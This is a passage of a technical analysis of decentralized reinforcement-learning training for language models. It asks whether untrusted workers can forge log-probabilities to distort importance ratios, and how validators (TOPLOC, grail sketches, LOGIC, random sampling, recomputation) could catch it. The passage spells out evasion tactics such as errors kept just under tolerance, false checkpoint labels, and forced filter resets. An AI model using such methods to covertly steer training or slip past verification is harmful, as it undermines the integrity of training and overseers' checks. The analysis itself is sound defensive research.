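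Cutting the learning rate from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$ kept the mismatch small with the same software. A purely numerical error should not depend on the size of the updates, so Zhang, Li and colleagues conclude that training moves the weights into regions where the two engines disagree more. However, their measure adds up the mismatch over a whole response, so longer responses alone would raise it. Average response length had grown from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 around step 100. They treated this jump as an early warning and began halving the learning rate some time after it, which stabilized models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

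The stability of training on stale rollouts also depends on the learning rate. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (Song, Xu et al., 2026) found that runs were unstable when staleness multiplied by the learning rate exceeded a threshold. The unstable runs collapsed after 32 updates at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and after 320 at $10^{-7}$. Lowering the learning rate therefore only delays collapse, unless it brings the product below the threshold.

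These results are compatible if the errors compound, which seems the most plausible reading of the evidence. Marek and Ryabinin describe a loop in which the trainer moves toward the sampler's slightly wrong probabilities, the sampler loads the new weights, and the same error pushes the trainer further. They credit *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2026) with identifying a similar feedback loop. A collapse would then need both a persistent error and updates large enough to amplify it, so removing either would prevent it.

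Li, Zhou and Lan accept such a loop only for stale weights, because the numerical part of the error stayed roughly constant in their runs. But those runs lasted 40 steps, and the model trained by Zhang, Li and colleagues did not collapse until around step 300.

Zhang, Kim and colleagues instead attribute collapse to a lack of clipping. When they made only one update per batch, every ratio was 1, so clipping never took effect, and GRPO collapsed within 800 steps. But Zhong, Ling and colleagues kept training stable without clipping once the engines matched, so a lack of clipping is probably not the whole explanation.

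A worker that forges log-probabilities could also introduce persistent errors, because it can repeat them after every update. Whether the errors compound would then depend on both their size and the learning rate.

### Chosen errors in classical off-policy evaluation

Off-policy evaluation uses data collected under one policy to estimate how well another would perform. A hospital could use it to judge a new treatment plan from the records of patients who followed the old one. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods*, Lobo, Singh and colleagues (2024) attacked five such methods, four of which use importance ratios.

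Lobo and colleagues tested methods that estimate the behavior policy from the data by fitting a model that predicts each action from the state, such as a patient's measurements. They altered the states rather than editing recorded behavior probabilities. The fitted model then returned wrong probabilities, which made the denominators of the ratios wrong.

They report that corrupting 3 to 5% of the observed states caused errors in a policy's estimated value of more than 340% in a simulation of HIV treatment and 100% in MountainCar, a simple driving task. However, the caption of their summary table gives the corrupted fraction as 1.0. Read literally, that means all the states, so it is unclear how much data was altered to produce these figures. The table below gives their ranges for three of the methods.

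| Task | No ratios | Ratios, normalized by their sum | Ratios, not normalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | 343–441% | 0–0.1% | 1.4–2.4% |
| MountainCar | 0.05–0.07% | 100% | 98–100% |
| Cartpole (balancing a pole) | 0% | 0.02–0.05% | 4 billion to 41 billion % |

The MountainCar figure comes from methods that use ratios, but the HIV figure comes from the method that doesn't, so it isn't evidence about wrong ratios. Normalizing the weights usually protected the estimate, but it failed in MountainCar.

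The enormous Cartpole error occurred even though Lobo and colleagues kept every estimated behavior probability at or above 0.01. This floor limits the ratio for one action to 100, but these methods multiply the ratios of successive actions, so two actions at that limit give a product of 10,000.

Random changes of the same size caused almost no error. In the HIV and cancer-treatment tasks, the choice of which records to alter made little difference, as long as the attack moved them in the most harmful direction.

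### How far these results apply to forged log-probabilities

The accidental errors in language-model training probably understate what a targeted forger could do, because nobody chooses them to match the advantage. A forger can give the same large error to every correct answer written in a certain style. Accidental errors can still vary with the advantage, as when Zhong, Ling and colleagues used recomputed denominators and the distortion was larger for tokens with negative advantages.

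In other respects, forged errors may be less dangerous than accidental ones. A mismatch affects every rollout, while a dishonest worker can falsify only its own. A mismatch also changes the text, because the sampler draws from slightly wrong probabilities, whereas a forger may submit properly sampled text with false log-probabilities. So even if training collapses when a mismatch reaches a certain average error, one worker might not be able to cause a collapse with forged errors of the same size.

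The classical figures probably overstate the effect on a trainer that limits its ratios. A cap of 10 on each token rules out both the single ratio of 100 and the product of 10,000. Lobo and colleagues also assumed an attacker who knew all the data and the evaluation method, whereas a rollout worker doesn't see the other workers' rollouts or the model weights the trainer will have at the time of the update. A trainer also collects new rollouts after each update, so it may recover from a bad update. The classical results are more relevant to rules that leave some ratios unlimited, such as ordinary GRPO clipping for wrong answers, and to uncapped whole-response ratios.

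A direct test would not need much hardware. Zhong, Ling and colleagues ran their GRPO experiments on one machine with eight GPUs. A researcher could use a matched sampler to exclude accidental errors, falsify the log-probabilities in 5% of the rollouts, first at random and then according to the advantage, and repeat both runs under several clipping rules. Comparing these runs with one that used unaltered log-probabilities would give the first measurement of how forgery affects a language model.

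## Can a validator detect a false log-probability?

A validator can detect a false log-probability if the error is large. It runs the submitted text through the model version that supposedly generated it and compares the resulting log-probabilities with the reported ones. It can't detect an error smaller than the ordinary numerical difference between two machines. It also misses false reports in rollouts it doesn't check, and both INTELLECT-2 and grail checked only a random sample.

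grail's validators compared reported log-probabilities with the model's own. INTELLECT-2's did not, and had no need to, because the trainer ignored the workers' values.

### One pass over the finished text

Generating a response is slow because the GPU has to reread the model's weights from memory for every new token. A validator already has the whole text, so it can process all the tokens in parallel in a prefill pass, as a model does when it reads a prompt (*VeriLLM*, 2025). *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) puts this at up to 100 times the speed of generation.

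The pass gives the validator its own log-probability for every token. Comparing this with the reported value gives the ratio $\pi_{\text{old}}/\mu$, which Guan and colleagues treat as the discrepancy factor. For an honest worker, it should be close to 1.

The validator needs the weights that generated the text. The trainer may have discarded them, but a validator can keep a copy of each checkpoint that the workers download. INTELLECT-2's relay servers, for example, stored the last five checkpoints. If a worker loaded new weights partway through a response, the validator would need both versions and would need to know where in the response the switch happened.

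The validator and the worker must also apply the same sampling settings. A validator that leaves out top-p sampling, for example, computes lower probabilities than an honest worker reports and may flag the honest report as false.

Even with the right weights and settings, the two values rarely match exactly. Ong and colleagues list several causes, including differences in GPU model, Nvidia software version and how the model is split across GPUs. Prefill also follows a different sequence of calculations from token-by-token generation, so rounding errors accumulate differently. In the runs by Li, Zhou and Lan, the average difference per token was at most about 0.02, but a few tokens can differ by far more. The validator therefore has to allow some tolerance.

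### How much a tolerance lets through

A worker that knows the tolerance can misreport every log-probability by just under that amount, always in the same direction. The table shows the factor by which this would multiply the importance ratio.

| Tolerance per token | Token-level ratio | Length-normalized ratio | Whole-response ratio, 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.001 | 1.001 | 7.4 |
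| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 485 million |
| 0.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 | $e^{100}$, about $10^{43}$ |
| 1.0 | 2.72 | 2.72 | $e^{2000}$, about $10^{868}$ |

With token-level ratios, a forger can gain very little from a tolerance of 0.05. A worker that supplies 5% of the rollouts and inflates one style of answer by 5% raises that style's average weight by about 0.25%. The worker could also push tokens past a clipping limit, but with a limit of 1.2 this works only on tokens whose true ratio is already above 1.14.

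GSPO clips length-normalized ratios at 0.0004 above one, so they are less safe than they look in the table. Understating every log-probability by slightly more than 0.0004 can remove a correct answer from the update. A tolerance of 0.05 is more than a hundred times too wide to prevent this.

With uncapped whole-response ratios, no realistic per-token tolerance is strict enough. Even with a tolerance of 0.001, a forger can multiply the weight of a 2,000-token response by seven.

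A tight tolerance also causes false alarms. If one honest token in 10,000 exceeds the limit by chance, a validator that rejects a response for a single violation would reject about 18% of honest 2,000-token responses. If the validator instead allows 1% of tokens to exceed the limit, a forger can falsify the log-probabilities of any 20 tokens in each such response by any amount.

A better rule would combine a loose limit on each token's error with a strict limit on the average error. Honest errors partly cancel over a long response, but a forger's errors don't if they all have the same sign. If honest errors are independent, average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.01, their average over 2,000 tokens has a standard deviation of 0.00022. A validator could reject averages more than four standard deviations from zero, or about 0.0009, and almost never reject an honest response. A forger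 could then multiply the whole-response ratio by at most about 6.

This works only if honest errors average out. With an 8-bit sampler, Li, Zhou and Lan measured honest differences that added up to 8.9 on long responses, so the limit on the average would have to be much looser.

### How grail checked its miners

Templar Research describes three groups of checks in grail-v0. Validators first confirmed that a file had the right structure and that its token IDs were in the model's vocabulary. They then checked that the prompt matched the one assigned to the miner and calculated the reward themselves. The remaining checks tested whether the correct model had processed the text.

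The most reliable of these used the model's final hidden state, the list of numbers it computes at each position just before turning them into token probabilities. The miner condensed this list into a four-byte sketch in three steps:

1. It picked the 32 numbers with the largest absolute values, which vary least between machines.
2. It replaced each with a bucket number from −15 to 15, using logarithmic spacing so that small rounding errors rarely changed the bucket.
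3. It multiplied each bucket number by a random coefficient between −127 and 127 and added up the results.

With only two numbers, in buckets 12 and −9, and coefficients of 40 and −30, the sketch would be (12 × 40) + (−9 × −30) = 750. If rounding on the validator's GPU moved the first number to bucket 11, the validator would get 710. This difference of 40 would pass, because the validator accepted differences of up to 50 near the start of the text and somewhat larger ones later.

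The validator compared sketches at 16 positions. Templar Research calculates that a miner without the right model would have a 0.16% chance of guessing one sketch and practically no chance of guessing all 16. The calculation assumes every possible sketch is equally likely, but sums of random terms cluster around zero. If typical bucket numbers are near 10, always guessing zero would match one sketch about 2% of the time, but would still have practically no chance of matching all 16.

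A miner can run the correct model, submit genuine sketches, and report false log-probabilities beside them. To catch this, grail-v0 separately checked that the reported log-probability of each chosen token matched the one from the correct checkpoint.

Templar Research doesn't give the tolerance for this match, and neither does one-covenant's README, which lists other protocol constants. We therefore can't calculate from these documents how far a miner could falsify a log-probability and still pass grail's check. The tolerance probably could not have been very tight in the first version, because miners could use any hardware and rewrite the mining software to make it faster.

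Later versions tried to remove the numerical differences. The README lists a shared routine and a fixed batch size of 16, both meant to give miners and validators bit-identical results. If this works across different GPUs, validators could reject almost any discrepancy, but the number they check would still come from the miner's separate scoring pass.

grail-v0 also looked at the probabilities that the validator's own model gave to the miner's tokens. If the 10th percentile of these was unusually low, a different model had probably written the text. This check doesn't use the reported log-probabilities. It concerns how the tokens were sampled, a separate problem that *DiFR* (2025) approaches by replaying the generation with shared random numbers.

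The penalties depended on how reliable each check was. A miner that failed the sketch comparison was excluded from the network for about two hours. An unusual probability pattern could occur by chance, so validators banned a miner only when a significant fraction of its sampled rollouts showed one. Templar Research doesn't say which of these rules applied to a log-probability mismatch.

### A valid TOPLOC proof can accompany a false number

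INTELLECT-2's workers also used Prime Intellect's TOPLOC method to send evidence about the final hidden state. For every 32 new tokens, a worker encodes the 128 largest values of a hidden state in 258 bytes. The validator recomputes the hidden state by prefill and compares the values. It rejects the evidence if more than 90 of the 128 values differ in their exponent, the part of a floating-point number that sets its scale, or if the remaining digits differ too much.

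In tests by Ong and colleagues, TOPLOC identified every substituted model and altered prompt without rejecting an honest worker. Honest proofs had at most 28 mismatched exponents. The accuracy is partly due to how Ong and colleagues chose the thresholds, which they based on the same error measurements. The margin between 8-bit and 16-bit computation was also small.

A token's log-probability follows directly from the hidden state $h_t$ used to predict it:

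$$\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = w_{y_t}\cdot h_t - \log \sum_v e^{\,w_v \cdot h_t},$$

where $w_v$ is a fixed vector of weights for token $v$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Once the validator has recomputed $h_t$, it can calculate the correct log-probability with one more step. But the TOPLOC comparison covers only the hidden state. If a file contained a separate column of reported log-probabilities, a worker could fill it with any numbers and the proof would still be valid.

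INTELLECT-2's validators also had several checks that Jaghouar and colleagues designed for other kinds of cheating. The table shows whether each would catch a false log-probability if a similar system used the workers' values.

| Check | What the validator requires | Would it catch a false log-probability? |
|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC proof | Hidden states match the model's | No |
| Termination | The response reaches the maximum length or ends with an end marker that had a probability above 0.1 | No |
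| Token sampling | Token probabilities cluster near 1, without a second cluster near 0 | No, if the validator computes the probabilities |
| Fixed prompts | The prompts match those determined by the worker's address, the step and its earlier submissions | No |
| Value bounds | Reported numbers, such as rewards and advantages, lie within set limits | Only extreme values |
| File format | The trainer can load the file | No |

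Extending the value bounds to log-probabilities would still be worthwhile. Requiring them to lie between −20 and 0 takes almost no computation and rules out positive values and extreme negative values such as −1,000, both of which some training rules handle badly. The check would not detect a report of −3 for a token whose true value is −1.

A system that uses TOPLOC could detect false log-probabilities by comparing the reported values directly with the validator's own. The validator has already run the compute-heavy part of the calculation, so the comparison would take little extra compute.

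### LOGIC compares distributions

*LOGIC* (Singh, 2025) describes a check that uses reported log-probabilities. Inference.net developed it for a network where third parties answer customers' requests on their own GPUs. The check is meant to catch operators who run a cheaper model than they claim. At each position, the operator returns the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens, rounded to 0.001. The verifier picks 10 positions at random, recomputes the log-probabilities there, and keeps the tokens that appear in both lists.

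The verifier then pools the values from all positions and compares the two pools with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. For every possible cutoff, the test compares the share of values below it in each pool, then takes the largest gap. A small gap gives a p-value near 1, and the verifier accepts the operator if the p-value is at least 0.95.

Two unrelated samples from the same distribution would pass this threshold only about one time in twenty. Honest operators pass because both machines score the same tokens in the same contexts, which makes the pools almost identical. In Singh's tests on a 3-billion-parameter model, honest operators had p-values above 0.999. The p-value was about 0.15 when the operator ran an 8-bit version and 0.006 when it ran a 1-billion-parameter model.

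The test separates these cases well, but it would be a poor defense against selective forgery. Suppose the verifier pools ten values from each of ten positions. If a worker falsifies seven of the 100 values and leaves the rest exact, the gap can't exceed 7%, and the p-value is still about 0.97. Only ten of the 100 values belong to tokens the worker wrote, and only those would enter an importance ratio. So the worker could falsify the written token's value at seven of the ten positions and pass. If it falsified the values for half the written tokens in a response, there would still be about a 95% chance that the ten checked positions include no more than seven of them.

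The pool also stays the same if a worker swaps the values of two tokens, such as −0.1 and −3.0. Singh tracks the correlation between paired values as well, which should expose many swaps, but gives no threshold for rejecting an operator on that basis. Correlation would not reveal a constant shift applied to every value. Comparing the same numbers token by token avoids these gaps.

### Checking a random sample

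Validators can save work by checking only some rollouts. If a validator checks each rollout independently with probability $q$ and recognizes every forgery it checks, the probability that $n$ forged rollouts all escape is

$$(1-q)^n.$$

With $q = 5\%$, the chance of escape falls quickly as the number of forgeries grows:

| Forged rollouts | Chance that all escape |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 60% |
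| 20 | 36% |
| 60 | 4.6% |
| 100 | 0.6% |

Random checks are therefore likely to catch a worker that has to forge many rollouts to have an effect, but they will usually miss a single extreme forged value. A rollout with a weight of 100 can dominate its batch, and a validator that checks 5% of rollouts misses it 95% of the time. The trainer has to limit that weight by clipping or capping the ratio. It could also send rollouts with unusual ratios to the validator first, since it computes the ratios anyway.

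A forger's chance of escaping depends on both the size of the validator's sample and how the validator chooses it. Suppose the validator selects half of the workers at random in each round and checks 10% of their rollouts. It still checks 5% of all rollouts, but a worker that forges 60 rollouts now has about a 50% chance of escaping, because half the time the validator checks none of its work. grail-v0's validators sampled both miners and rollouts, so the simple formula would overstate their chance of catching a miner within one window. A miner that forged repeatedly over many windows would still risk being caught.

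The validators also sometimes checked only some of the token positions within a rollout. If a forger falsifies 10% of the tokens and the validator compares log-probabilities at 16 random positions, the validator misses the forgery about 19% of the time. With 32 positions, the minimum in the later README, it misses the forgery about 3% of the time, but it would still miss a single false token among 1,000 97% of the time. Comparing every log-probability would be safer and add little computation, because the model already has to process all the tokens before a sampled position.

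The worker must not know in advance which rollouts or positions the validator will check. Ong and colleagues rely on this uncertainty to make honesty the profitable choice for every rollout. one-covenant's README describes challenges derived from drand, a public source of random numbers, combined with blockchain data. This prevents the validator from favoring certain miners, but a miner that learned the challenge before committing to its log-probabilities could report true values at the checked positions and forge the rest.

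Detecting one forgery also doesn't remove the ones the validator didn't check. If a worker submits 60 false rollouts and the validator checks 5%, it examines three on average and leaves 57 unchecked. When the validator finds a false rollout, the network should discard everything the worker has pending. INTELLECT-2 rejected the whole file and evicted the worker, but rollouts from the worker's earlier files might already have reached the trainer.

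### Training before the checks finish

Because grail-v0's trainer learned from rollouts while validators were still checking them, a miner could influence one window of training before anyone detected a forgery. The run made roughly 320 updates in 100 windows, so each window contained about three updates. The later version described in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* trained only on verified rollouts.

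Templar Research considered the risk acceptable. The trainer took rollouts only from miners with a good record, and a cheating miner would lose its income. A two-hour ban covers about 20 six-minute windows. The payment formula raised each miner's share of the rollouts to the fourth power, so a miner that produced twice as many rollouts as another earned 16 times as much. A ban would therefore take the most income from large miners, which could also do the most damage.

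These incentives work only if miners want to earn money. Someone who wanted to change the model's behavior could build up a good record, forge a full window of rollouts, and accept the ban. An attacker with several identities could do this repeatedly. The best miner produced more than 7,000 rollouts per window, compared with about 128 from a single GPU running the standard software, so one participant could supply a large part of the data.

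Templar Research reports, without describing the experiments in detail, that a single window of cheating did not destabilize learning. But a forger who wanted to favor one style of answer would avoid destabilizing the model. Banning the miner afterwards doesn't undo its influence on the weights; the trainer would have to return to an earlier checkpoint and discard all the updates since.

Waiting for the checks would probably have had little effect on training. INTELLECT-2's trainer read only accepted files, and validation typically took less than a minute. In one of its two main runs, enough verified rollouts for a batch were ready about 22 minutes after the new weights had reached the workers, so the checks accounted for little of that delay. For grail-v0, waiting would have made the rollouts one window older. In a single comparison, a grail-v0 run trained on rollouts up to eight updates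 old closely matched one trained on fresh rollouts.

A trainer that waits for validation may still learn from forged rollouts, because validators may not check every rollout before accepting them. INTELLECT-2's validators kept their delay short partly by checking random subsets of the submitted data. If a similar network used reported log-probabilities and checked 5% of the rollouts, it would accept the other 95% based only on those checks.

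## Does recomputing the log-probabilities on trusted machines solve the problem?

Recomputing the log-probabilities makes forging them pointless if the trainer ignores the values that workers send. The trainer must still compute the denominator of the importance ratio, using either the weights it already holds or the weights that generated the text. The first option is convenient, but those weights are newer than the text, so the ratio no longer corrects for the rollout's age. Using the original weights preserves that correction, but someone has to store them, load them and establish that they are the right ones.

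### Newer weights leave the age uncorrected

Let $\pi_{\text{start}}$ be the policy the trainer holds when it begins an optimization step. INTELLECT-2 used this policy for its denominators, which gives the gradient estimate

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[\sum_t \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_t)}\,A\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t)\Big], \qquad \text{where} \qquad \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{start}}} = \frac{\pi_\theta}{\mu}\times\frac{\mu}{\pi_{\text{start}}}.$$

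The recomputed ratio starts at 1 and measures only how far the model has moved since the start of the step. It equals the correct token-level ratio multiplied by $\mu/\pi_{\text{start}}$, the same distortion that would occur if every worker reported the newer probability instead of the true one. If a token's probability rose from 0.4 to 0.5 between sampling and the start of the step, the token gets 0.8 times its correct weight. If the probability fell to 0.3, the token gets 1.33 times its correct weight. A larger batch doesn't remove this bias, but no worker can change it by reporting a different number.

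To see the effect of the bias, suppose each complete answer has its own adjustable score and the baseline is the samples' mean reward. At the start of the step, the expected gradient for an answer's score is $\mu(y)A(y)$, but it should be $\pi(y)A(y)$. In the following example, the model has mostly stopped making one mistake and has begun making another.

| Answer | Old probability | Current probability | Push with newer-weights denominator | Correct push |
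|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.50 | 0.50 | +0.250 | +0.250 |
| Old mistake | 0.49 | 0.20 | −0.245 | −0.100 |
| New mistake | 0.01 | 0.30 | −0.005 | −0.150 |

All three pushes have the right sign, but the trainer mostly corrects the old mistake and barely discourages the new one. Once the workers load newer weights, the new mistake appears in their rollouts and the trainer begins to correct it. The correction is only delayed, which may be why short delays do little harm.

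Jaghouar and colleagues saw no harm from delays of up to four steps in a small trial with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a context length of 2,048 tokens. Their main run used a model about 20 times as large and sequences of up to 32,000 tokens, so the trial is weak evidence about it. The main run's learning rate of $3\times10^{-7}$ probably helped, because small updates keep the old and new policies close together. At the other extreme, Li, Zhou and Lan never refreshed their sampler's weights, and accuracy with this kind of denominator fell to zero.

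Fu and colleagues also tested delays on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with less reassuring results. Standard PPO uses the old policy both as the denominator of the ratio and as the reference point for clipping. Their "decoupled" objective keeps the old policy in the denominator but clips relative to the weights held just before the update. The table gives percentage scores on AIME 2024. Without staleness, the score was 42.0.

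| Maximum staleness | Old policy for both jobs | Decoupled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.8 | 42.1 |
| 2 | 40.0 | 41.8 |
| 4 | 23.3 | 42.2 |
| 8 | 35.7 | 41.0 |
| 16 | 35.8 | 38.7 |
| No limit | 34.0 | 36.9 |

Fu and colleagues attribute the poor results in the middle column partly to clipping around an outdated policy, which pulls the model back toward its earlier, worse versions. INTELLECT-2 avoided this problem by clipping around recent weights, even though it left out the correction for age. That could explain why it tolerated a delay of four steps. However, each score comes from a single run, and the score is lower at a limit of 4 than at 8, which suggests a lot of noise.

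### Old weights keep the correction but are hard to obtain

If the trainer recomputes the log-probabilities with the weights that generated the text, the importance ratio is $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}}$. This ratio accounts for every update since sampling and doesn't use the worker's reported log-probabilities, but it doesn't correct the training-inference mismatch.

This remaining error matters in long runs. In experiments by Zhong, Ling and colleagues, training with recomputed denominators eventually deteriorated even without any forgery. The usual remedy multiplies by $\pi_{\text{old}}/\mu$, which again requires the reported value. A network with untrusted workers could instead recompute on a trusted machine using the sampling engine's own software, which should come closer to $\mu$ but not match it exactly.

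Guan and colleagues call the difficulty of obtaining $\pi_{\text{old}}$ the missing-old-logit problem, logits being the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. They measured the cost of storing and reloading snapshots of old weights on a 4-billion-parameter model and on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model:

| | 4B model | 30B model |
|---|---|---|
| Storage for five snapshots | 40 GB | 76 GB |
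| Loading one snapshot | 7 s | 14 s |
| Scoring text with old weights | 45 s | 147 s |
| Total extra time per step | 95 s | 178 s |

Scoring the text took more time than loading the weights. A summary table in the same paper lists only 25 seconds of extra time for the small model and 150 seconds for the large one, so the timings are rough. The storage figure for the large model also looks low. Thirty billion parameters in a 16-bit format take about 60 GB, four times the size given for one snapshot, so the figure may cover only one machine's share. Both measured runs crashed, after 77 and 11 steps, and Guan and colleagues could not determine whether the snapshots caused the crashes.

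Guan and colleagues' alternative, a separate scoring model, saved or lost time depending on how they divided the hardware. When the scoring model had half as much hardware as the trainer, scoring and updating took 284 seconds in total, compared with 305 when the two did not overlap. When it had a third as much, the total rose from 237 to 254 seconds. Scoring then took 243 seconds and the update took 206, so the trainer had to wait. They give no comparable timings for stopping the workers before each update to score their unfinished text.

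In PPO-EWMA, their cheaper substitute, the decay setting $\beta$ determines how far back the moving average of the trainer's weights reaches. The average's center lies $\beta/(1-\beta)$ updates in the past, so for rollouts up to $W$ updates old, they set

$$\beta \approx \frac{W}{W+2},$$

which puts the center at $W/2$. With $W = 6$, for example, $\beta$ is 0.75 and the average is centered three updates back.

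The following scores are unweighted averages over five sets of simulated customer-service and delivery tasks. In every run, the workers were at most three versions behind.

| Weights used for the old policy | 4B model | 30B model |
|---|---|---|
| Newer weights available to the trainer | 39.4 | 42.3 |
| None, interpolated probabilities | 39.5 | 43.1 |
| Moving average | 42.6 | 46.9 |
| Exact old weights | 44.2 | 47.8 |

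Recomputing with the exact old weights led to scores about five points higher than recomputing with newer weights, and the moving average recovered most of the difference. In INTELLECT-2's trial, newer weights carried no such penalty. One possible reason is that Guan and colleagues limited the ratio to within about 1% of 1, so even a slightly wrong reference could remove useful training data. They also compared the recomputed values with the sampler's, which INTELLECT-2 did not. Their results therefore don't show how well any of these references would work in a trainer that ignored reported values.

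The old weights may be easier to obtain in a decentralized network than in a data center, because the trainer already publishes each checkpoint to its workers. INTELLECT-2's relay servers held five checkpoints, about 310 GB in total, which would have covered the run's usual delay of two steps.

### Some responses come from several checkpoints

Recomputation is simplest when one set of weights generated the whole response. Many fast systems load new weights in the middle of a response. Whether a trusted machine can reproduce the probabilities then depends on the KV cache, which stores the model's intermediate results for earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new token.

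AREAL's workers discard the cache when new weights arrive and rebuild it with those weights. Each token therefore comes from a single checkpoint that has processed all the preceding text. Fu and colleagues prove that such a response is equivalent to one sampled from a single behavior policy that switches checkpoints at the same positions. To recompute the log-probabilities, a trusted machine runs the text through each of those checkpoints and keeps only the log-probabilities of the tokens that checkpoint generated. A response from three checkpoints requires three sets of weights and up to three passes.

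Other systems keep the old cache to save time. *PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025) describes a worker that continues with new weights while still using the cache computed with the old ones. *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes the same choice. In these systems, the tokens after a switch depend on both the new weights and the old cache, so no single checkpoint reproduces their probabilities. A trusted machine could replay the response by changing the weights at the same positions and keeping the old cache, but it would need to know exactly where the worker switched.

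Ignoring the old cache might cause only a small error. Piché and colleagues simulated weight changes about every 64 tokens in responses of up to 2,048 tokens from a 7-billion-parameter model. Keeping the old cache instead of rebuilding it moved the resulting distribution only slightly further from that of the newest checkpoint. They measured this distance as an average, so individual tokens could still have large errors.

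The easiest solution is to let each worker finish generating before it loads new weights. *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for small batches, which avoids both mixed responses and cache rebuilding. Waiting is slower, however. In Fu and colleagues' tests on four machines, interrupting workers to load new weights increased generation throughput by 12% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 17% for a 7-billion-parameter one. A network that relies on recomputation might accept the slowdown because it would then need only one old checkpoint to recompute each response's log-probabilities.

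### The sampling settings have to match

Like a validator, the trusted machine has to apply the worker's temperature and truncation settings. Temperature is easy to reproduce because the software only divides the logits by a known number. Truncation is harder because tiny numerical differences can change which tokens remain.

Suppose the sampling engine gives three tokens probabilities of 0.850, 0.051 and 0.050, and top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their total reaches 0.9. It keeps the first two. If the training software computes 0.850, 0.050 and 0.051 for the same tokens, it keeps the first and third. An honest worker may have drawn the second token, but that token's recomputed probability is zero, so computing the importance ratio would require dividing by zero.

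The network can avoid this problem by prescribing a temperature of 1 and no truncation, so that the model's ordinary probabilities are the sampling probabilities. *A-3PO* (Li, Wu and Shen, 2026) used these settings in its experiments. Recomputation can't establish that a worker followed them, because it only gives the probability the text would have had under the prescribed settings.

### A checkpoint label is also a claim

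To recompute the log-probabilities with old weights, the trainer has to know which weights to load. If it relies on a version number that the worker records, as in the setup described by Li, Ling and colleagues, a dishonest worker could sample from version 12 and report version 10.

The trainer would then correctly compute a probability for the wrong policy. If a token has a probability of 0.5 under version 12 and 0.4 under version 10, the false label multiplies its ratio by 1.25. The worker can score its text with every checkpoint it has kept and choose the most useful label, but it can't choose an arbitrary denominator, as it can when it reports the value directly. It would usually gain little with token-level ratios and checkpoints a few updates apart, but small differences in log-probability add up in whole-response ratios. If a response's log-probability differs by 2.0 between the two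 versions, the false label changes its weight by a factor of 7.4.

The trainer therefore needs separate evidence that each checkpoint label is correct. TOPLOC and grail's sketches are both meant to show that a worker used the right checkpoint, and *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* says grail's proof is partly meant to reject outdated checkpoints. But a tolerance wide enough to allow for differences between GPUs might still accept a checkpoint from one update earlier, since its hidden states would be very similar. The two checkpoints' token probabilities would probably be similar too, which would limit the error in token-level ratios but not necessarily in whole-response ratios.

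The trainer can reduce the worker's freedom by assigning the checkpoint, as INTELLECT-2 did, instead of relying on the worker to report which one it used. INTELLECT-2's trainer computed the denominators of its ratios with newer weights, so a false label could not have changed a ratio. A worker that used older weights could only have supplied staler text.

### Some shortcuts bring the reported value back

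A system can recompute log-probabilities and still be open to forgery. AREAL's decoupled objective is an example:

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{prox}}}{\mu}\,\min\big(uA,\ \text{clip}(u,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big), \qquad u = \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{prox}}}.$$

The trainer recomputes $\pi_{\text{prox}}$ with the weights it holds just before the update, but it still takes $\mu$ from the sampler. If this formula were used with untrusted workers, a false $\mu$ could not affect clipping, since $u$ doesn't contain it. A forger therefore couldn't remove a token's gradient by pushing its ratio past the clipping limit, as it can under ordinary PPO. But the formula doesn't cap the factor in front, $\pi_{\text{prox}}/\mu$. Reporting 0.004 for a token with a true probability of 0.4 would multiply that token's weight by 100, whether the answer was right or wrong.

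A-3PO saves the forward pass for $\pi_{\text{prox}}$ by interpolating between the reported and current log-probabilities. It gives the reported value a share of $1/d$, where $d$ is the rollout's staleness, or the full share if $d$ is zero. The unclipped weight is still $\pi_\theta/\mu$, because $\pi_{\text{prox}}$ cancels out. The ratio that clipping limits, however, becomes

$$u = \Big(\frac{\pi_\theta}{\mu}\Big)^{1/d}.$$

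With an upper clipping limit of 1.2, a token in a right answer can reach a weight of $1.2^d$, where $d$ is its staleness. This maximum is 1.2 at a staleness of 1, about 2.1 at 4, and about 4.3 at 8. The code by Li, Wu and Shen calculates $d$ from a version number attached to each token. If an untrusted worker supplied that number, it could make its rollouts look older to raise the maximum, then understate the probabilities to push the weights up towards it. Rejecting rollouts above a maximum staleness would restrict this attack but not prevent it.

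Li, Wu and Shen developed the method to speed up training on trusted machines, where it performed well. With it, an 8-billion-parameter model reached a final reward of 0.623, compared with 0.627 when they recomputed $\pi_{\text{prox}}$. AReaL's documentation page *Proximal Log-Probability Approximation* lists the interpolation as the "production mode". Guan and colleagues found that a training run with log-linear interpolation was almost identical to one that used the equivalent wider limits on the original ratio.

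PPO-EWMA can still use the reported probabilities when it filters data. Guan and colleagues drop data when the moving-average policy and the sampler's probabilities disagree too much. Without adjustment, the average sometimes fell so far behind that fewer than 2% of tokens passed the filter, so they replace the average with the current weights whenever less than 90% of tokens pass. If untrusted workers supplied the probabilities, a worker that contributed more than 10% of the tokens could trigger this reset by falsifying the probabilities for all of its tokens. The reset would change the reference policy for every worker's rollouts. To prevent this, the trainer would have to leave reported values out of its filters and resets as well as its ratios.

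### What the extra pass costs

verl's *Recipe*, a documentation page on asynchronous training, gives timings for a 7-billion-parameter model with responses of up to 28,000 tokens. In the synchronous runs, the trainer recomputed the old log-probabilities for every batch:

| GPUs | Whole step | Recomputation | Share of step | Model update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
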